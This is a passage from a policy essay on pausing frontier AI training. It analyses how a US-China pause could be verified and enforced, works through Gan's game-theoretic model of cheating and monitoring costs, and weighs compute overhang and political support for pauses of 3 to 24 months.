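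Dodge and Hochberg's example of the legal brief and the email concerns the use of a finished model. A pause restricts the training of new ones, and large training runs need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. They want the United States to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment much more strictly, and officials enforcing those controls would have to track many of the same chips that inspectors would track during a pause. Their evidence that smugglers evade the current controls is a good reason to expect some hidden chips, but it doesn't show that a government could hide enough to matter within six months.

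Their worry about unequal enforcement is more convincing. Independent courts, journalists and employees who can change jobs would make a secret American project harder to sustain than a Chinese one. An agreement that relied only on whistleblowers would therefore favour China. Inspectors with the same access in both countries would reduce the difference but probably not remove it.

Much of the disagreement is about how much uncertainty a government should accept. No inspection system can prove that a hidden laboratory doesn't exist. If an undetected laboratory could get only a few weeks ahead, governments could reasonably accept a high chance of missing it, unless the pause began shortly before AI could take over its own development.

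### What has to follow detection

Finding a violation doesn't stop it. Dodge and Hochberg point out that the victors of the First World War knew Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles's limits on its armed forces, but lacked the political will to enforce them. After Iran's Natanz plant was exposed in August 2002, the UN Security Council took until December 2006 to impose sanctions, and the plant kept operating. A response that slow would come too late in a pause of six months, or even two years.

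Plans for verifying AI agreements often leave out what happens after a violation is detected. *How to Catch a GPU*, for example, ends its analysis at detection. Daley warns that discovering a forbidden run after the model has been trained and copied provides "information, not a warning". He calls for checks during training, a fast way to challenge suspicious activity, and escalating penalties. Early penalties could include stricter inspections and the loss of access to the other country's markets.

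Before the pause began, the governments would have to agree on how to investigate a suspected laboratory. They could first ask for an explanation through the new incident channel between the United States and China, then send inspectors within days if the answer didn't satisfy them. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its members the right to demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state, which can't refuse. No member has used that right, perhaps partly because accusing another state is politically risky. Routine visits to randomly chosen sites would make each inspection seem less like an accusation.

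An agreement could also treat refusing inspectors as a violation in itself, so that the accuser wouldn't have to prove what was inside the building. This would save time, but governments would still need protection against false alarms. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq largely because they believed it had banned weapons, and investigators later found no stockpiles. A suspicious building should be enough to justify an inspection, but a serious penalty should require much stronger evidence.

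If inspectors confirmed a violation, they would want to have the chips switched off immediately and to find every copy of the new model's weights. Finding the copies would be much harder because they are small and easy to move. Choussat and Khoja suggest that a state whose inspectors were shut out could block exports, disrupt suppliers or sabotage the other side's training runs. Export controls can take months to have an effect. Sabotage could be faster, but it might start a wider conflict, especially if the accusation was wrong.

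The simplest response to a violation is for the other countries to resume their own training, which they could do within weeks if their companies had kept their researchers and chips ready. This threat would hardly deter anyone near the end of a six-month pause, since everybody was about to resume anyway. It would deter more early in a two-year pause, because the violator would lose many months of its rivals' restraint. But resuming would restart the race that the pause was meant to stop, so governments would need milder penalties for small violations.

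## How the length of a pause changes the odds

Suppose two countries agree to pause, and the one behind would need twelve months of secret work to catch up with the leader. If it starts cheating on the first day of a three-month pause, the leader will resume training nine months before it can catch up, even if nobody notices the cheating. In a thirty-month pause, it could start at almost any time in the first two years and still overtake the leader before the pause ends. It would also need less time if it started late, because it would have more chips.

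These figures come from the November 2026 model by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. The model also shows when two governments would stop thinking a pause was worth the cost of monitoring it.

### The leader and the follower

The model's capability scale runs from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader stops at 0, with the follower 0.058 behind, which corresponds to a lag of six months. If the follower cheats, its monthly progress from its own research and from diffusion (what it picks up from the leader) is

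a × 2^(t/12) × r + k × (F − B).

F is the leader's level, B is the follower's, and t is the number of months since the pause began. The follower's own research starts at a speed of a = 0.0016. The factor r rises from 0.87 to 1 as the follower catches up with the leader, because better models speed up research. Diffusion closes k = 10.6% of the remaining gap each month.

At the start, the follower gains about 0.0014 a month from its own research and 0.0062 from diffusion. Diffusion therefore supplies 81% of its initial progress, and much less as the gap closes. The 81% comes from the values of a and k, which Gan chose to fit the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time, and nobody has measured it.

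The term 2^(t/12) accounts for the growth of compute. Companies keep installing chips during the pause, and Gan assumes their compute doubles every six months, or quadruples each year. That only doubles the speed of research, so the follower's own research becomes twice as fast each year and its catch-up time keeps falling.

| Month when cheating starts | Months needed to draw level | Slowest average detection time that still deters cheating |
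|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 months |
| 6 | 10.25 | 27 months |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 months |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 months |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15 months |

### What monitoring has to achieve

The last column comes from a game between the two governments. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1.0 if both race. If one cheats and its rival doesn't respond in time, the cheater gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. If inspectors discover the cheating in time, the rival resumes training and both governments get 1.0.

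Let m be the average number of discoveries per month and w the months available for a response. The chance that inspectors find nothing in that time is e^(−mw), so cheating doesn't pay if

3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5,

which means that m × w must be at least 0.383. Inspectors then have a 32% chance of catching the follower in time. This is enough because a government that gets caught loses much more than it could gain by cheating. But a government that cheats anyway still has a 68% chance of success, and reducing that to 10% at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring.

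Monitoring also costs money. In the example, each country pays 27 × m, where m is the average number of discoveries a month, and gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing. Neither will therefore pay for monitoring that makes more than 0.056 discoveries a month, or one every 18 months on average. At that rate, inspections deter cheating only if there are at least 6.89 months to respond. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months in month 18.9 of the pause, after which adequate monitoring would cost each country more than it gains from cooperating.

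Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, while doubling the cost prevents an agreement from the start. The countries could also agree that the follower will do as much safety research as the leader, and let inspectors check this. In Gan's illustration, this lowers the risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%. Both countries then have more to lose from a breakdown, so cooperation lasts until month 25.5.

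Gan's example is a 36-month pause. In a 24-month pause, a follower that started cheating in month 18.9 would need almost seven months but have only five left. By the same figures, only pauses longer than about 26 months would reach the point where monitoring costs too much.

If inspectors took an average of two years to find a disguised site, the middle of the range estimated earlier, they would deter Gan's follower only until about month ten. A six-month pause would end before then, but deterrence would last through a two-year pause only with better inspectors or if the violator had fewer advantages.

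### How far to trust month 18.9

Gan's six-month doubling time comes from the compute used to train individual models since the early 2010s. The model's input should be the growth of all installed compute, which has probably been a little slower. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) summarises an Epoch AI estimate that total capacity doubles every seven months, with a 90% range of six to eight. Epoch AI has also found that the capacity added each quarter now doubles every nine months. If that continues, total capacity will eventually double every nine months too.

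Solving Gan's equations again with a doubling time of seven months moves the last date for cooperation from month 18.9 to between months 21 and 22. A doubling time of nine months moves it to about month 27. A pause might slow growth further by making companies less willing to buy chips. Gan also tried a doubling time of three months, which brought the date forward to month 10.9.

Giving the follower more compute has a larger effect. In the main example, the follower's own research goes only as fast as it would with 1.7% of the leader's compute. According to Parrack's comparison, China has about a ninth of America's AI compute. In Gan's results for more evenly matched rivals, a follower with that share of the leader's compute would start the pause 7.6 to 9.1 months from catching up, and cooperation would fail between months 2.5 and 8. A follower that was six months behind but had as much compute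 as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement with it could work at the baseline cost of monitoring.

A follower with equal compute could therefore win even during a six-month pause if it started cheating in the first two months and nobody stopped it. A three-month pause would end before it could win. A Chinese follower would need more than six months, so a six-month pause looks safe even on these less favourable figures, though with a much smaller margin than in the main example.

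The payoffs are judgements too. If the leader expected 55% of the control over AI after a race instead of 50%, the follower would gain less from cooperating and the date would move forward to month 10.8. A payoff of 3.2 for successful cheating also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. A follower that cheated from the first day of Gan's 36-month pause would pass the leader's frozen level, but the leader would resume and still reach the top of the scale first, in month 39.6.

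The payoffs in Gan's game are based on a 40% risk of catastrophe if both countries race, but the rest of the model implies 80%. With the higher figure, the leader at the start of the pause would rather let a cheating rival get ahead than restart the race. Its threat to resume would become credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and monitoring would become too expensive after month 10.4. A short pause depends less on this threat because both countries already know when the leader will resume.

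### Adding set-up time

Gan's follower continues its normal research in secret as soon as it decides to cheat, without having to convert a building or recruit, vet or move staff. Adding those delays would raise the 18.9-month figure, provided they came after the decision to cheat and inspectors had a chance of noticing the preparations.

Suppose set-up took two months, and inspectors were as likely to discover it as the training that followed. By Gan's equations, cooperation would then last until about month 26 of the 36-month pause. With three months or more of set-up, it would last until the follower no longer had time to catch up before the pause ended. Even the shortest friction estimates for an existing team are about two months, so leaving out set-up time changes the result considerably.

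The date would not move if the follower had prepared before the pause or during its early months. A government that quietly recruited staff and converted a building in the first year of a long pause would have no set-up left to do in month 18. Secrecy might still slow the follower once it was ready, since it would have fewer chips and its researchers would find it harder to learn from others. In Gan's model, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter adds 1.5 months to its catch-up time, and halving the rate of diffusion adds about three months.

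The agreement would not last as long if the leader were slow to resume training after cheating was discovered. A one-month delay would move the date from 18.9 to 14.8, and a two-month delay would move it to 10.9. A country that dismissed its researchers or let its clusters fall out of use during a pause would therefore make cheating more attractive.

### Compute overhang

If companies keep installing chips during a pause, they build up extra computing capacity that nobody may use for frontier training. This is called compute overhang. When the pause ends, companies can use that capacity to progress faster than before and make up some of the lost time.

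Gan's equations roughly indicate how large this rebound is. Normally, moving from 0 to 1 on the capability scale takes 18 months. The table shows what happens if everyone pauses at 0 and then devotes the usual share of their compute to research.

| Length of pause | Compute at the end, compared with the start | Months from restart to the top of the scale | Net delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 times | 16.1 | 1.1 months |
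| 6 months | 2 times | 14.4 | 2.4 months |
| 12 months | 4 times | 11.2 | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 16 times | 6.5 | 12.5 months |

By this estimate, a six-month pause delays the most advanced AI by less than three months. A 24-month pause delays it much longer, but the most dangerous stage then passes in about a third of the usual time. If compute doubled every nine months, companies would have 6.3 times as much of it after the 24-month pause, rather than 16 times as much.

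Many critics think pauses are counterproductive, and Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 debate, explains why. If AI improves gradually, developers can find and fix problems in weaker systems first. A pause could instead lead to a sudden jump to a system much more powerful than any they have seen.

Gan (2026) finds in a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, that a faster restart can also reduce risk. In that analysis, part of the danger builds up with each month that a powerful AI model is in use. A 12-month pause at the bottom of the scale adds a year with a fairly safe model and shortens the time with the dangerous ones. This lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if safety research during the pause achieves nothing. If the pause starts more than 12.8 months into the climb, the model in use is already so dangerous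 that waiting raises the overall risk.

The rest of the danger in the model comes from training stronger systems, and it depends on how far capability advances, not how fast. But it seems quite likely that sudden progress is disproportionately dangerous, since people need time to notice that something has gone wrong and change course. If so, the early pause might increase risk after all.

### The dispute over the rebound

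How much AI progress would rebound after a pause is uncertain. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) looked for precedents in several hundred graphs of technological progress. The closest match was the land speed record. The Second World War halted its rise in 1939, while engineers continued to improve engines and developed the jet. The record rose little until 1963, when a jet-powered car took it and two years of very rapid gains followed. Even then, it didn't quite return to its earlier trend.

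The study suggests several reasons rebounds are rare. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with stricter rules. Investors and talented people leave for other fields, and manufacturers put less effort into improving an input when its main customers stop buying. According to a reply on the AI Impacts blog, AI may be different because compute could be its main bottleneck, and compute will keep getting cheaper during a pause.

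The lack of precedents is weak evidence, because outside events seldom stop a technology for a while and then let it continue freely. The reasons in the study also apply mostly to long bans. In a six-month pause with a fixed end, companies would have little reason to cancel chip orders or let researchers go. Development would probably rebound almost completely after a short pause, but there would be much less unused compute to cause the rebound than after a long ban.

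Progress might still not return fully to trend, because developers learn from each generation of models. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives the example of a 10^28 FLOP training run, which would go better if the company had done a 10^27 FLOP run a year earlier. It puts the likely outcome between a full return to trend and progress that resumes at its old speed. It also suggests raising a limit on training gradually instead of removing it all at once. After a six-month pause, this could mean letting companies use their new chips for frontier training in stages, though inspectors would have to stay longer to check.

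### What a few months could achieve

The organisers of the 2023 debate couldn't find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter calling for one. Most people thought the companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. That is a good objection to a pause on large runs alone, but a pause on all frontier training would also stop the preparation. The other objection was that after six months the world would be in the same position, but with more compute and perhaps a smaller lead for the more careful developers.

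How much a pause helps depends on how quickly safety research reduces danger. In Gan's companion paper, a laboratory that puts all its compute into safety research takes 2.9 months to halve the danger of every later model. With the usual 5% of compute, it takes about eight months. A three-month pause would cut the danger by about half at best, with all the compute, and by about a quarter with the usual 5%. These figures come from fitting the paper's model to a judgement by the AI Futures Project. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and if it achieves little, a pause of a few months would barely reduce the danger.

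In Gan's simulations of a mutual pause, too, the first year lowers the risk of catastrophe the most. The probability falls from 80% in a race to 27% with a 12-month pause, 7% with 24 months and 2.3% with 36. These figures assume that the danger is over once the first country reaches the top of the scale. If the other country's AI remained dangerous until it also reached the top, the risk with a 24-month pause would be 79%.

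*Pause For Thought* describes a more popular option in the debate, the "surgical pause". Developers would stop just before AI became dangerous, because safety researchers learn more from advanced models than weak ones. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers the interests of people alive now, many of whom would die without the medical advances that superintelligence might bring. Under many assumptions, he finds it best to move quickly to AI with general human-level abilities and then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

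Gan's companion paper gives some support to delaying the start of a pause. In one version of its model, safety research becomes more productive as AI models improve, and older findings gradually lose their value. A 12-month pause then works best if it starts 9.2 months into the 18-month climb. In practice, developers may not know when they have reached that point, and starting later would leave a violator with less far to go.

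Many people who worry about AI think a pause of months would be far too short. *We're not ready*, an essay from 2023, argues that adequate information security could take years to build and that even decades might not be enough for the necessary breakthroughs in alignment. But its author would still have preferred the world to pause immediately. The essay is a good argument against expecting a short pause to make superintelligence safe.

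A few months are more useful for limited tasks that companies already know how to do. The outside reviews that OpenAI agreed to in November 2026 take six weeks to four months, so evaluators could finish similar ones during a six-month pause and the company could act on the results. Companies could also fix known weaknesses in how they secure their model weights. If AI agents can do much of the safety research, people could get more done in the same time, as long as they understood the results and could trust the agents. Competent management might then matter more than a few extra months.

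### Whether a short pause would stay short

A pause with a fixed end date may last longer than planned. AI Impacts points out that the coalition that won a temporary ban will usually still exist when the ban is about to expire, and will then be defending the status quo. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany ordered a three-month moratorium that became part of a permanent phase-out of nuclear power. The 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests was followed by a lasting treaty ban in 1963, although testing resumed in between.

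Other moratoriums, such as the one before the Asilomar conference, have ended fairly quickly. Powerful companies and investors would want frontier AI training to resume, and either government could refuse to renew an agreement, so automatic extension seems less likely than in Germany. But some governments would probably ask for more time if inspectors hadn't finished their work or nobody could show that the next models would be safe.

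A government that expects a pause to be renewed has more reason to cheat, so an agreement could end automatically unless both governments voted to renew it. But then either government could more easily end the pause too early.

### Using political support early or late

Another objection is that a short pause could use up political support needed for a more important one later. *AI pause* (Grace, 2026) describes people who think of this support as limited "pausing credit". If governments stop AI development now and nothing alarming happens, the public may conclude that the danger was exaggerated.

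Grace thinks an early pause is at least as likely to help. Governments can't stop development the moment it becomes necessary, because they need time to agree and prepare. After one pause, they would know how to do it again, and fewer people would believe that a pause was impossible. Grace also thinks the public dislikes AI but feels powerless to influence it, so a successful pause could increase support.

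Commenters on her post disagreed about whether the response to Covid-19 supports this. Governments learned a lot from it, but many people came to resent the restrictions, and opponents have had years to organise. One commenter replied that lockdowns disrupted everybody's life, while a pause in AI research would hardly affect most people. That distinction is fair for a pause of several months, since customers could keep using existing models. Another thought an early pause was about equally likely to help or hurt the chances of a later one.

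In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht prefers improving the current course of AI development through smaller changes to risking a drastic intervention. There is very little evidence on how a first pause would affect political support for a second. A pause that ended on time and produced visible results, such as completed safety reviews, would presumably damage that support less than one that dragged on or failed because somebody cheated.

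### Pauses of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months

The comparison below assumes that both countries pause at today's frontier. The response times for 12 and 24 months use Gan's model and include no set-up time for the violator.

| Length | What limits cheating | Verification needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Set-up time, even for many violators that have begun to prepare | Checks that the large declared sites have stopped frontier training |
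| 6 months | Set-up time for an unprepared violator, a shortage of hidden chips for a prepared one | Inspectors at declared laboratories and data centres within weeks, and a basic search for hidden sites |
| 12 months | The shortage of hidden chips and the risk of discovery | Continuous inspections, a register of chips, and detection and response within about 8 to 12 months |
| 24 months | The shortage of hidden chips, if inspectors can maintain it, and the risk of discovery | All of the above, tracking of new chips, and detection and response within about 7 months by month 16 |

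The seven months in the last row may be too generous. Gan's results imply that if the follower had about as much compute as China, only 4.6 to 5.9 months would remain to respond to cheating that began after a year. Inspectors would usually find a disguised site too late, so protection would have to come mostly from limiting how many chips the violator has.

Verification gets much harder as a pause lengthens from six months to twelve, because the time needed to set up a covert laboratory no longer provides most of the protection. The two governments could agree to renew the pause after six months only if the inspections needed for a longer one are in place, including an agreed count of each other's chips.
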